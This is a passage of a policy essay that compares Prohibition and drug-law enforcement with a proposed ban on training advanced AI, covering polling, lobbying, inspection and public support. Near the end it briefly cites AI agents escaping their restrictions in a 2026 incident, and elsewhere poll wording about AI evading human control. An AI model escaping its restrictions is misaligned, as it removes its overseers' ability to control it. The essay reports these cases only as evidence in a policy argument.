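Defendants found it hard to challenge this pattern in court. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), public defenders in Los Angeles showed that the defendant was Black in all 24 of the crack cases of this kind that their office closed in 1991. The Supreme Court ruled that this did not entitle the defendants to see the prosecutors' records. They first had to produce some evidence that people of other races had committed the same offence and escaped federal prosecution. Such people are hard to find because offenders whom the authorities leave alone usually have no case file.

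The United States Sentencing Commission, which writes federal sentencing guidelines, proposed treating crack and powder cocaine equally in 1995, but Congress rejected the change. In 2010 Congress raised the amount of crack that brought a five-year minimum sentence to 28 grams, which cut the powder-to-crack ratio from 100 to 1 to about 18 to 1. A 2018 law let people still in prison under the old rule ask for a shorter sentence.

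Cannabis offers a clearer example of unequal enforcement because the penalties for possession did not depend on which form of the drug a person used. In 2010, US police made about 784,000 arrests for cannabis possession. About 29 million Americans had used the drug in the past year, so there were about 2.7 arrests for every 100 users. The American Civil Liberties Union calculated that police arrested Black people for possession at 3.7 times the rate of white people, although 14 per cent of Black people and 12 per cent of white people said they had used cannabis that year.

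Part of the racial gap in cannabis arrests may come from how people bought the drug. Rajeev Ramchand and two colleagues analyzed survey data from 2002 and found that Black users were about twice as likely as white users to buy cannabis outdoors and three times as likely to buy from a stranger. Both make arrest more likely. But the police also choose which streets to patrol, and buying indoors from a friend breaks the same law.

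In Gallup's polls, support for legal cannabis rose from 12 per cent of Americans in 1969 to about two-thirds in the 2020s. Unequal arrests became a prominent argument for legalisation. But few Americans want to legalise heroin or cocaine, even though those bans have been enforced at least as unequally. Unfair enforcement seems able to weaken a ban that people already doubt, but when people still fear the drug, they may respond by reforming the penalties rather than ending the ban.

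### How far support for Prohibition fell

Modern opinion polls did not exist for most of Prohibition, so historians rely partly on mail ballots from the Literary Digest, a popular magazine. Time reported that about 550,000 of 905,000 voters in the 1922 ballot wanted to modify or repeal the law. Most of those wanted to modify it, for example by allowing beer and wine. In 1930 the magazine mailed 20 million ballots and received 4.8 million back. The New Zealand Herald's *Prohibition Law* (1932) reported an early 1932 count from 17 states, with 625,806 votes for repeal and 149,526 against. The final majority for repeal was smaller.

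| Literary Digest ballot | Keep or enforce the law | Modify it | Repeal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1922 | 39% | about 40% | about 20% |
| 1930 | 30% | 29% | 40% |
| 1932 | about 26% | not offered | about 74% |

The 1932 ballot had no middle option, so people who wanted to allow beer but keep whiskey illegal had to choose one side. This may exaggerate the large jump in support for repeal between 1930 and 1932. The share who wanted to keep the law changed much less, falling from 39 per cent in 1922 to about 26 per cent in 1932. On these figures, Prohibition as Congress had written it may never have had majority support after its first two years.

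The ballots reached an unrepresentative sample of the public, and people with strong feelings were probably more likely to reply. *President Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* recounts that the same magazine predicted in 1936 that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt by 54 per cent to 41. Roosevelt won with 61 per cent. But another poll on prohibition had a similar result to the magazine's. A group of 375 newspapers collected about 1.7 million votes in 47 states in 1926, and Time's *PROHIBITION* reported a majority for the existing law in only two, Kansas and South Carolina.

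Working people seem to have been especially hostile to Prohibition. At two factories in Reading and Detroit, only 539 of 5,452 workers (about 10 per cent) voted for enforcement in 1922, according to The Literary Digest's *Final Returns In "The Digest's" Prohibition Poll*. Two factories cannot represent the whole working class, but the result fits the Wickersham Commission's account of resentment over beer.

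Election results are better evidence because the votes had consequences. García-Jimeno compared local results in state referendums on alcohol before Prohibition with results from Prohibition's last years, including the 1933 elections on repeal. The share of "wet" votes (those against Prohibition) rose by about 13 percentage points in the average county and about 24 points in a smaller sample of cities.

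### Learning from crime

García-Jimeno (2016), in *The Political Economy of Moral Conflict*, tries to explain this shift with a mathematical model of how cities learned how much crime the ban caused. People in the model differ in their moral views of alcohol, which hardly change, and in their beliefs about how much crime Prohibition will cause, which can change quickly. Each city's voters use both to decide how strictly to enforce the law. Stricter enforcement shrinks the alcohol market but can also raise the murder rate. Voters see the murder rate, revise their beliefs, and choose again the next year. If the ban seems to cause more crime than they expected, they vote for less enforcement, and the alcohol market recovers.

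A simplified example shows how quickly voters' beliefs can change. Suppose they think there is a 10 per cent chance that enforcing the ban causes murders, which is odds of 1 to 9. They then see a year with many murders, which is three times as likely if enforcement causes murders as if it does not. The odds become 3 to 9, a 25 per cent chance. A second such year raises the chance to 50 per cent, and a third to 75 per cent.

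Voters learn less about the ban from a bad year in a city that barely enforces it. If such a year is only 1.5 times as likely when the ban causes murders as when it does not, three bad years raise voters' estimate of the probability that it does from 10 to just 27 per cent. Strict enforcement therefore does more harm but also helps voters learn faster. In simulations for García-Jimeno's 2011 draft of the same paper, cities whose voters began with less optimistic beliefs enforced the law less and had fewer murders, but the voters' opinions changed more slowly.

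García-Jimeno fitted the model to 66 cities from 1911 to 1936, using records of police spending, homicides, drunkenness arrests and alcohol laws. The results suggest that voters were very optimistic at first, including many who had no moral objection to drink. Enforcing Prohibition raised the homicide rate by 15 per cent. As voters lost faith in the ban and cities relaxed enforcement, the alcohol market returned to 60 per cent of its earlier size. That is close to Miron and Zwiebel's estimate of drinking in the later years of Prohibition.

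The model fits John D. Rockefeller Jr.'s famous change of mind particularly well. He never drank and had given large sums to the Prohibition campaign. In June 1932 he announced his support for repeal. He still did not approve of drinking, but he wrote that the benefits of the ban were "more than outweighed by the evils" that had grown up since it began.

Using the same cities throughout avoids the problem with early national homicide figures, which rose as states with more violence joined the records. But the simpler comparisons in the supplement provide only limited support for the 15 per cent estimate. For several years in the middle of Prohibition, homicide was up to 3 per 100,000 people higher than before, but none of these increases is statistically clear. There is clearer evidence that homicide rose more in cities with more Catholics, immigrants and other groups that tended to oppose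 Prohibition, and fell more there after repeal. These cities probably had larger illegal markets.

The estimates also depend on the version of the model. In the 2011 draft, the alcohol supply never fell by more than about 35 per cent, but in the published version it was still 40 per cent below its original size after a partial recovery. The measure of enforcement is a city's total police spending, which also paid for work unrelated to liquor. The model is a plausible account of how opinion could turn so fast, but it does not rule out other causes.

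The Wickersham Commission had a different explanation for the loss of support, which did not depend on the public learning about murders. Many people had supported Prohibition to get rid of saloons, not to stop moderate drinking, and they had what they wanted once the saloons closed. They disliked a law that treated a glass of wine with dinner as a danger to society, and raids and wiretaps turned some of these reluctant supporters into opponents. This helps explain why so many people wanted to modify the law in 1922, several years before the violence of the late 1920s.

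### The Depression as a rival explanation

The economic collapse after the stock market crash of October 1929 gave people new reasons to want alcohol back. Brewing would create jobs, and Roosevelt argued in the 1932 campaign that legal alcohol would raise badly needed tax revenue. If this was what changed people's minds, Prohibition's enforcement problems may have had little to do with its end.

The timing counts against the Depression as the main cause of Prohibition's loss of support. Majorities in the 1922 and 1926 polls already wanted to change the law, and New York had repealed its enforcement act six years before the crash. García-Jimeno also found that cities with weaker finances did not turn against Prohibition more sharply in either 1928 or 1931. This is evidence against the idea that voters wanted alcohol taxes to rescue their own city's budget, but it does not test the effect of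 unemployment or of hopes for federal revenue.

A private survey for Hoover's 1932 campaign seems to show that Prohibition mattered more to voters than the Depression did. Norpoth (2018) draws that conclusion in *The American Voter in 1932*, and also concludes that most people did not blame the government for the slump. Pacific Standard's *The Latest Poll Results* reports that interviewers questioned 5,235 people face to face, an improvement on mail ballots.

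But the survey seems to have missed many of the people whom the Depression hurt most. Rauchway (2023), in *What did U.S. Voters Want from the New Deal in 1932?*, reports that unemployment was 13 per cent among respondents who had moved from Hoover to Roosevelt and 8 per cent among those who stayed with Hoover, when the national rate was around 23 per cent. Of those who switched, 77 per cent wanted more spending on public works, which suggests that the economy mattered a good deal to them. According to a post on the economics website Econlib, Hoover had also beaten an opponent of Prohibition by 18 points in 1928, when the economy was booming.

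The 1928 election is a poor test of opinion on Prohibition, because the two parties' platforms were similar on the subject and many Protestants voted against Al Smith for being Catholic. It does show that people could dislike the law and still vote for a candidate who defended it. Most likely, dissatisfaction grew before the Depression, which then made repeal urgent and led many people who had wanted to modify the law to support ending it.

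### Fairness and obedience

The voters in García-Jimeno's model care about crime and morality, but not about whether the police treat people equally. The psychologist Tom Tyler has argued that fair treatment matters a great deal, because most people obey most laws without expecting punishment. He studies legitimacy, the public's belief that a law and its enforcers deserve to be obeyed.

For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tyler asked 1,575 people in Chicago in 1984 how often they broke six everyday laws, including those against speeding, littering and shoplifting, and questioned about half of them again a year later. People who considered the authorities legitimate reported breaking these laws less often, while the perceived risk of punishment made little difference. Believing that an act was wrong mattered even more than legitimacy. People's view of the authorities depended more on whether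 the police and courts had listened to them and treated them impartially than on whether they had won their case.

If this is right, selective enforcement can increase lawbreaking. People who see the police ignore hotels and raid tenements lose respect for the law, and some of them stop obeying it. The number of offenders (N) rises while the number officials can punish (K) stays the same, so the chance of punishment falls for everyone, and officials have even more offenders to choose from. Prohibition also lacked the moral support that Tyler found important. The Wickersham Commission described a large part of the public as irritated by a constitutional "don't" on a matter "where they saw no moral question".

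Tyler's survey cannot prove that fairness causes obedience. It relied on people's own reports of mostly minor offences, and law-abiding people may simply think better of the police. The criminologists Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep concluded in a 2017 review that later research had not established the causal link either.

Experiments have produced mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, researchers randomly selected 30 of 60 roadside breath-test operations and had officers there follow a script that explained the test and invited drivers' views. Drivers at those operations rated the police as fairer than drivers at the other 30 did. A similar trial in Scotland found no improvement, and some ratings were worse. Neither trial measured whether drivers later broke fewer laws.

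In 2022, David Weisburd and colleagues published a larger trial, in three American cities, that did measure crime. Some officers received 40 hours of training in fair treatment before patrolling high-crime areas. Recorded crime was 14 per cent lower in those areas than where officers did not have this training, and the trained officers made far fewer arrests. But residents did not rate the police as clearly more legitimate, so it is uncertain whether crime fell for the reason Tyler proposed.

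This evidence supports treating people fairly, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that unfair enforcement caused mass disobedience in the 1920s. Nobody surveyed bootleggers' customers about legitimacy at the time. Many drinkers would probably have kept buying bootleg whiskey even if the police had been well run, because they liked it and saw nothing wrong with it.

### Unequal enforcement of an AI ban

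A ban on the largest training runs would involve far fewer possible offenders than alcohol or drug bans did, because a few companies own most of the world's AI compute. If, for example, 40 organisations could train a model above the legal limit and a regulator could carry out 200 inspections a year, it could inspect each organisation five times. Officials would not have to pick a few offenders out of millions, and a company could not complain that inspectors had ignored its competitors.

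This advantage depends on what the law forbids. If 1 per cent of the world's roughly 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 were in groups of 100, inspectors enforcing a strict limit on compute would have to find and check 2,200 sites. Banning possession, as S. 5493 would for systems with a precursor trait, would create many more potential offenders. If a popular open-weight model had such a trait, everyone who had downloaded it could be breaking the law.

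The authorities would then have to choose whom to pursue, as Prohibition agents did, though they might choose different people. Large companies that use open-weight models are much easier to check than people who run them at home, so enforcement might fall mostly on companies. That would be less cruel than raiding tenements, but it would miss the most secretive users, whom a government has most reason to fear.

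In García-Jimeno's model, voters learn from what they can see, which suggests that a ban on advanced AI could lose support even if it were enforced fairly. Voters would see higher prices, cancelled products and perhaps foreign competitors moving ahead. If the ban prevented a catastrophe, they would see nothing happen and could not tell whether the danger had been real. Supporters of Prohibition could at least point to closed saloons and fewer cirrhosis deaths.

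If the regulator supervised only a few companies, each decision would also be worth more to the company concerned, and politicians would be more tempted to interfere. A charter to build advanced AI under S. 5493 could be worth billions of dollars. The industrial alcohol permits of the 1920s were worth much less, but the Wickersham Commission still found that political interference with them had been particularly bad. A regulator could inspect every AI company equally and still give charters only to the government's friends. Such favouritism might be easier to prove than in the crack cases, because a rejected company would know which competitors had received a charter.

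Governments may also exempt themselves or their allies. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. When the US government relaxed its June 2026 order against Anthropic's models, it let selected companies and agencies use Mythos again before the public got Fable back. The staged return may have been sensible, since defenders of computer networks needed Mythos. But a permanent arrangement like this would let some organisations keep abilities that were banned as too dangerous for everyone else. Rivals would also have reason to suspect that a military laboratory was doing the forbidden training.

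The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had a similar inequality since 1970. It recognises five countries as nuclear powers and requires every other member to do without nuclear weapons. India called this discriminatory, never joined, and built its own bomb. In 2008 the United States persuaded the main nuclear exporters to sell India civilian technology anyway, which made the rules look even less equal. Even so, only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The treaty promised members without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear power and committed the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament. Countries asked to give up advanced AI while others kept it for their armed forces would probably demand something comparable.

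## Whether the public would accept a ban on advanced AI

In 2026 polls, most Americans said they wanted the government to restrain AI. Support for a ban depended largely on which other options the poll offered.

### What the polls asked

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a plan to pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently. It published the survey in the week after Sanders and Casar announced their bill. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that 68 per cent supported the plan and 25 per cent opposed it. Support ranged from 72 per cent of Democrats to 63 per cent of Republicans. The question combined two policies, so people who wanted a pause but not a permanent ban could not say so.

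Three months earlier, the AI Policy Institute had asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording. The ban would make it illegal "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than any that now exists, until research had proved such systems safe. With no regulation, only users would be responsible for illegal acts. With guardrails, companies would have to build in safety measures, including ones that stop AI from helping to make biological weapons or evading human control. In the table, the first number in each pair is the percentage who chose the first option.

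| Choice offered | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban or no regulation | 63–17 | 73–11 | 56–24 | 60–17 |
| Temporary ban or guardrails | 21–66 | 26–64 | 18–69 | 19–66 |
| Guardrails or no regulation | 78–8 | 82–7 | 77–9 | 74–8 |
| No new local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57–21 | 63–19 | 49–30 | 59–14 |
| No new local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38–47 | 44–44 | 29–54 | 41–42 |

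The same people answered all five questions, so at least 42 per cent of them (63 minus 21) chose a ban over no rules but not over guardrails. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets support for the ban mainly as a rejection of unregulated AI.

According to *New Polling*, the AI Policy Institute works to convince policymakers and the public that AI needs public oversight because superintelligence could cause a catastrophe, and it has a sister organisation for advocacy. The wording of its poll favoured guardrails by describing them as preventing AI from evading human control. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that guardrails would do this, but a voter who believes they would has little reason to want a ban. Supporters of a ban and supporters of regulation disagree mainly about whether such guardrails can work.

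Another answer in the same survey suggests that voters are less hostile to a ban than the 66–21 result implies. 82 per cent agreed that companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. That amounts to a conditional ban, though the statement does not use the word. At least 48 per cent of the sample must have agreed with it and also chosen guardrails over a ban. But people tend to agree with a statement when they aren't given the other side, so 82 per cent is probably too high.

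Pollsters with no stake in the policy have also found that most people prefer something milder than a halt. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) gave Americans four options for the pace of AI development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, reports that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

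Support looks higher when a poll combines permanent and conditional bans. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, surveyed 2,000 adults in the autumn of 2025. It reported in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) that 64 per cent said nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever. The institute separated the two views when it asked about "expert-level" AI, a less advanced kind. Only 17 per cent wanted to rule it out forever, while 40 per cent wanted to wait for proof of safety and control. A year later, the communications firm Bryson Gillette found that over half of voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

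A pause that ends when a regulator has set rules, like the one in S. 5493, could therefore draw support from many more people than the permanent prohibition in the same bill.

### Why early support predicts little

Prohibition at first seemed to have overwhelming support. Congress sent the Eighteenth Amendment to the states in December 1917, and the necessary 36 had ratified it by January 1919. Of the 48 states, only Connecticut and Rhode Island never ratified it. Yet in the Literary Digest's 1922 ballot, only 39 per cent wanted to keep or enforce the law as it stood.

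One reason for the gap is that state legislators, not voters, ratified the amendment. For two decades, the Anti-Saloon League had helped elect politicians who voted dry and defeat those who did not, whatever their other views, so Prohibition had more support among politicians than among the public.

A ban on advanced AI has the opposite problem. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that leading Democrats avoided endorsing Sanders's AI pause in August. But politicians' opinions can also shift quickly. When Sanders became the first member of Congress to back a moratorium on data centres in late 2025, most Democrats who were asked about it rejected the idea. By August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum were calling for state-level pauses.

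Prohibition also drew support from people who wanted different things, and many of them lost interest once the saloons had closed. Support for restricting AI is similarly mixed. Quinnipiac found in September that 52 per cent of Americans worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent worried more about AI agents doing harm on their own. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. A ban on superintelligence would do little to prevent misuse of existing models or protect the jobs they threaten. Some supporters might stop backing the ban if other laws dealt with these problems,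 or if it passed and layoffs continued.

The people in these polls have also not yet experienced the drawbacks of a ban. García-Jimeno found that support for Prohibition fell by 13 percentage points in the average county and by 24 in a sample of cities. If support for the Sanders–Casar plan fell by the same amounts, it would drop from 68 per cent to 55 or 44 per cent. This is only a guide to scale, but it suggests that a lead of 43 points could disappear within a decade.

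Support can also grow after a ban begins. Ireland banned smoking in pubs in March 2004. Geoffrey Fong and colleagues surveyed Irish smokers before and after, and found that the share who supported a total ban in pubs rose from 13 to 46 per cent. Smokers could see that the pubs stayed open and the air was cleaner. Supporters of an AI ban would find it harder to point to such visible benefits.

The underlying unease about AI does seem durable. In surveys by the Pew Research Center (2026), the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, to 52 per cent in August 2023, and was still 52 per cent in June 2026. But people can remain uneasy about AI without supporting prison sentences for building it.

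### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against the centres almost everywhere. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. These results are better evidence than polls because the votes had consequences, and some communities gave up tax revenue and construction jobs. But opponents usually chose where to hold the votes, so those places were probably more hostile to data centres than the country as a whole.

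The votes are also weak evidence of what the public thinks about superintelligence. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) found that Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65 to 24 per cent. When Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons, 72 per cent chose electricity costs, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise. The list did not include fear of AI itself, which some opponents may also have felt. Still, a company could meet all three objections by paying for its own power plant, reusing its cooling water and building far from any houses, and could then train any model there.

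The AI Policy Institute's figures suggest that rules on AI would win over some opponents of local data centres. Support for a local ban fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was data centres with guardrails. The guardrails included job protections, such as retraining for workers, so the drop does not measure concern about safety alone. Democrats still split evenly between the two options.

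Opposition to new local data centres has grown much faster than support for regulating AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports surveys of largely the same people in early spring and again in June and July. The share opposed to new data centres in their area rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose by less than three points, which could be chance.

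This hostility is useful but unreliable support for a ban on training. It could help pass a law like S. 4214, which would stop the construction of new data centres and so leave less compute for training. But residents who mainly want lower electricity bills may lose interest once they no longer fear higher bills.

### What people already have

Prohibition took beer away from people who were used to drinking it, but a ban on training future models would not take away the chatbots people already use. Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher, recommends letting people keep running existing AI systems, partly because this reduces the economic cost and political difficulty of a ban. That advantage depends on the law leaving existing models alone, and critics dispute whether S. 5493 would.

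OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows how people can react when a company withdraws a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT. Many users preferred GPT-4o's warmer manner, and some compared the change to losing a friend. After users protested, OpenAI restored the model for paying customers within days. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests. OpenAI said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day, though that was probably several hundred thousand people.

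A government that banned a popular model could expect complaints from people like these, and unlike OpenAI, it would have no newer model to offer them. But they wanted to keep an old model, not get a more powerful one, so a ban that kept existing models running would have given them what they asked for. The episode therefore counts strongly against banning the use of present models, but only weakly against banning the training of new ones.

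Barnett's larger worry is that a ban will become harder to pass each year because dependence on AI will grow. As companies, armed forces and households build AI into their routines, the immediate drawbacks of restraint become easier to see. People may also come to support further development because AI does dangerous work for them, contributes to medicine, or keeps them company.

Americans' opinion of AI has worsened as more of them have used it. Quinnipiac found that the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 per cent in April 2025 to 51 per cent in March 2026. Over the same period, the share who thought it would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 per cent. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that more people described themselves as knowledgeable about AI than two years earlier, and that the share who thought it did more harm than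 good rose from 31 to 39 per cent in a year. The change was largest among adults under 30.

Annenberg's summer survey compares people by how often they had used AI in the past month.

| View | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 64% | 60% | 60% |

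Heavy users were far less gloomy about AI than non-users but almost as likely to want more regulation. The sample had only 253 non-users, so the eight-point difference on regulation could be due to chance, but the 25-point difference on AI's effects is too large to be explained by chance. Among heavy users, 63 per cent wanted more regulation, so a majority would still want it if every American used AI heavily and came to share their present views. The survey cannot show whether using AI changes people's minds, because people who already like AI probably use it more. The question was also about regulation in general, and a heavy user may want safety tests but reject a ban.

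People might also oppose a ban because of benefits they hope AI will bring. Medicine was the only one of 13 areas in Annenberg's 2026 surveys where more people expected AI to do good than harm, by 57 to 16 per cent. If companies could argue convincingly that a banned model would have helped to cure a disease, patients and their families would become sympathetic opponents of the ban. The US Food and Drug Administration faced similar opposition in October 1988, when AIDS activists besieged its headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The agency had been protecting patients from untested medicines, but many of those patients were dying and preferred to take the risk. It later created a faster route to approval. Supporters of an AI ban could reply that existing models and specialised medical AI would remain legal, but this would persuade patients only if those systems kept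 producing new treatments.

### Companies, investors and lobbying

The few companies that own most AI compute would suffer the largest direct losses from a ban on training. That avoids turning millions of people into opponents, but these companies would be wealthy opponents with good reason to act together. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little at stake.

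Suppose a ban costs five companies $20 billion a year each, and the lower risk of catastrophe is worth $500 a year to each of 260 million American adults. The ban is worthwhile, because the total benefit is $130 billion a year and the total cost is $100 billion. But each company has enough at stake to spend heavily on lobbying and can afford hundreds of lobbyists to fight the ban, while each adult has only $500 at stake, little influence alone, and an incentive to let others campaign.

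Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, just as they already lobby against regulation. Their leaders tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and they expect to profit from it personally. The companies could also use their own AI systems for persuasion. Barnett cites one case where an AI company apparently funded an AI-generated news site meant to discredit the company's critics.

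The alcohol industry had similar advantages and still lost. Brewers and distillers were rich and organised, and before the federal income tax began in 1913, alcohol taxes provided about a third of federal revenue. The income tax made the government less dependent on alcohol taxes. Brewers and distillers also failed to defend each other. Many brewers presented beer as a healthy alternative to whiskey and hoped a ban would cover only spirits.

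AI companies are not fully united either. Ortutay and Sanders report that even leaders of companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. These companies would lose future products in a pause, but it would also protect their lead over newcomers, and they could go on selling access to their existing models. A chip maker such as Nvidia depends much more on continued expansion, so a law that allowed companies to run existing models could divide the cloud companies from their suppliers.

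In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This makes it harder for the companies to win a public argument, as the November votes on data centres suggest. Public distrust matters less when a lobbyist speaks privately to a member of Congress about an exemption, or to the new regulator about a charter.

A ban would also cause losses outside the industry. In late 2025, Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta made up roughly a quarter of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. If a ban cut their value by 40 per cent, a saver with $100,000 in a fund that tracked the index would lose about $10,000. About six in ten American adults own shares, many of them through retirement accounts. Electricians and builders would lose work, and towns would lose tax revenue they had expected. Axios notes that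 politicians of both parties used those jobs and taxes to justify data centres until recently.

Such losses would probably weaken support more than the companies' own complaints would, because ordinary voters would feel them. Barnett points out that investors are financing data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, so the potential losses grow with each new site. A ban would destroy less wealth if it came after a collapse in AI shares than if it came during a boom.

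### Inspectors in data centres and in homes

Few people enter data centres, so a ban that inspectors enforce there would hardly intrude on private life. Prohibition agents, by contrast, searched cars and tapped telephones, and some of the powers they gained outlasted Prohibition. In *Carroll v. United States* (1925), a bootlegging case, the Supreme Court let officers search a car without a warrant if they had good reason to believe it held contraband, a rule American police still use. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the court allowed agents to tap a bootlegger's telephone without a warrant. That decision stood until 1967.

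Critics of a long pause on AI fear that its enforcement would become far more intrusive. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that an indefinite pause would probably need "a worldwide police state" to keep it from eventually failing. Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, warned that a global government strong enough to enforce a ban would make permanent tyranny much more likely.

They argue that a ban on AI research has to be global, because work banned in one country can move to another. They also argue that if training methods keep improving, people will eventually be able to build a dangerous system on a personal computer, so the authorities have to monitor personal computers everywhere. This second point is more troubling for a ban that relies on controlling chips. At the rates of progress that Peter Barnett cites, a training run that now needs a large data centre could fit in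 an office within two to eight years. Inspectors who began with a few hundred data centres would then have to visit offices and homes, or the ban would lapse.

Defenders of a ban can reply that ordinary regulation has held back other technologies for decades without a police state. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission authorised no new reactor construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs, slower growth in electricity demand and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island contributed as much to this as the rules did. Reactors are also enormous and cannot be copied, and France, South Korea and China went on building them.

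Human gene editing is a closer comparison, because a small laboratory can do it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies. Scientists around the world condemned the experiment, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. No one has openly repeated it on that scale since, although no government searches homes for gene-editing equipment. Most researchers consider the practice wrong, at least for now, and colleagues, journals and hospitals would probably notice an attempt. AI research has no comparable taboo, and successful AI research would bring much larger profits than gene editing.

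Methods might also improve more slowly under a ban. Once investors and talented researchers had moved to other fields, the past decade's rate of improvement would no longer be a good guide. Matthew Barnett has accepted that existing institutions might manage a pause of about 50 years by gradually tightening regulation, but he thinks a pause of 1,000 years would require something more drastic. His objection is therefore much stronger against the permanent prohibition in S. 5493 than against a pause of a decade.

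Even a shorter ban could become intrusive if efficiency improved at the fast end of the range. Scher and colleagues oppose monitoring home computers, but their plan would already require inspectors to interview researchers and look for groups of 17 chips. A government could reassure people by setting strict legal limits on searches of private homes, as the Volstead Act did. But under those limits, the ban might stop working once people could train dangerous models at home, and legislators would then have to choose between ending the ban and loosening the limits.

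### A disaster that does not happen

A successful ban would produce little evidence that it was needed. Suppose some people think unrestricted AI has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster, and others think the risk is zero. If the ban prevents all disasters, both groups would expect none while it is in force, so ten years without one would support neither view.

Many voters may not reason this way. A voter might start by giving the two views equal odds, then see ten quiet years pass and forget that the ban was in force. Without a ban, the chance of ten quiet years under the pessimistic 10 per cent view would be 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. This voter would therefore cut the probability of that view from 50 to about 26 per cent, and might conclude that the ban had been unnecessary. A more effective ban would turn more voters of this kind against it.

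The year 2000 computer problem had a similar aftermath. Many old programs stored only the last two digits of the year and might have treated 2000 as 1900. The US Commerce Department estimated that repairs in the United States cost about $100 billion. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people decided that the danger had been a hoax, and critics pointed out that countries that had spent much less also had few failures. Specialists answered that the repairs had worked, but the public had seen only the expense and the lack of serious problems.

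Research on natural disasters suggests that voters seldom reward prevention. In a 2009 study, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with presidential election results in American counties. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparation. Politicians therefore had little electoral reason to fund preparation, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar spent on it saved about $15 in later damage.

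Floods return often enough to remind people of the danger. A government that banned superintelligence would have to rely on smaller incidents as reminders, such as agents escaping their restrictions at OpenAI in July 2026. If existing models stayed in use under the ban, more such incidents would probably follow, and a regulator could publicize them along with any illegal projects it stopped. But better safeguards would make the incidents rarer, and people might then feel safe enough to want the ban lifted.

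## How bans end and what replaces them

Prohibition was unpopular for years before it ended. The ban was part of the Constitution, so repeal needed two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and any 13 of the 48 states could have blocked it. In 1930 Senator Morris Sheppard of Texas, who wrote the Eighteenth Amendment, said repeal was about as likely as a hummingbird flying to Mars with the Washington Monument tied to its tail, but it passed in 1933.

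### The campaign for repeal

*Repealing National Prohibition* (Kyvig, 1979) gives much of the credit for repeal to a few well-organised groups. The Association Against the Prohibition Amendment, which dated from 1918 and received large donations from the du Pont family of industrialists, argued that each state should make its own liquor laws. The Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform made it harder to claim that women wanted the ban. Its nearly 7,300 members in Delaware, a state of about 250,000 people, canvassed voters and drove supporters to the polls.

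In the 1932 election the association spent more than $300,000 on races for Congress, almost a quarter of what the Democratic national committee spent. The Democrats promised repeal and won by a landslide. Kyvig thinks the Depression was the main reason for their victory, but many politicians believed that Prohibition had decided it, and they acted on that belief. In December, 272 members of the outgoing House voted for repeal. That was six short of two-thirds, but 85 more than had supported a resolution against Prohibition that spring.

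The Depression also made tax revenue more attractive. The association estimated that the government was losing $1 billion a year, and Roosevelt told a crowd of 100,000 that this money was going to criminals. In spring 1933, without waiting for the states, Congress amended the Volstead Act to allow beer with up to 3.2 per cent alcohol. Federal taxes and fees on beer raised more than $4 million in about a week.

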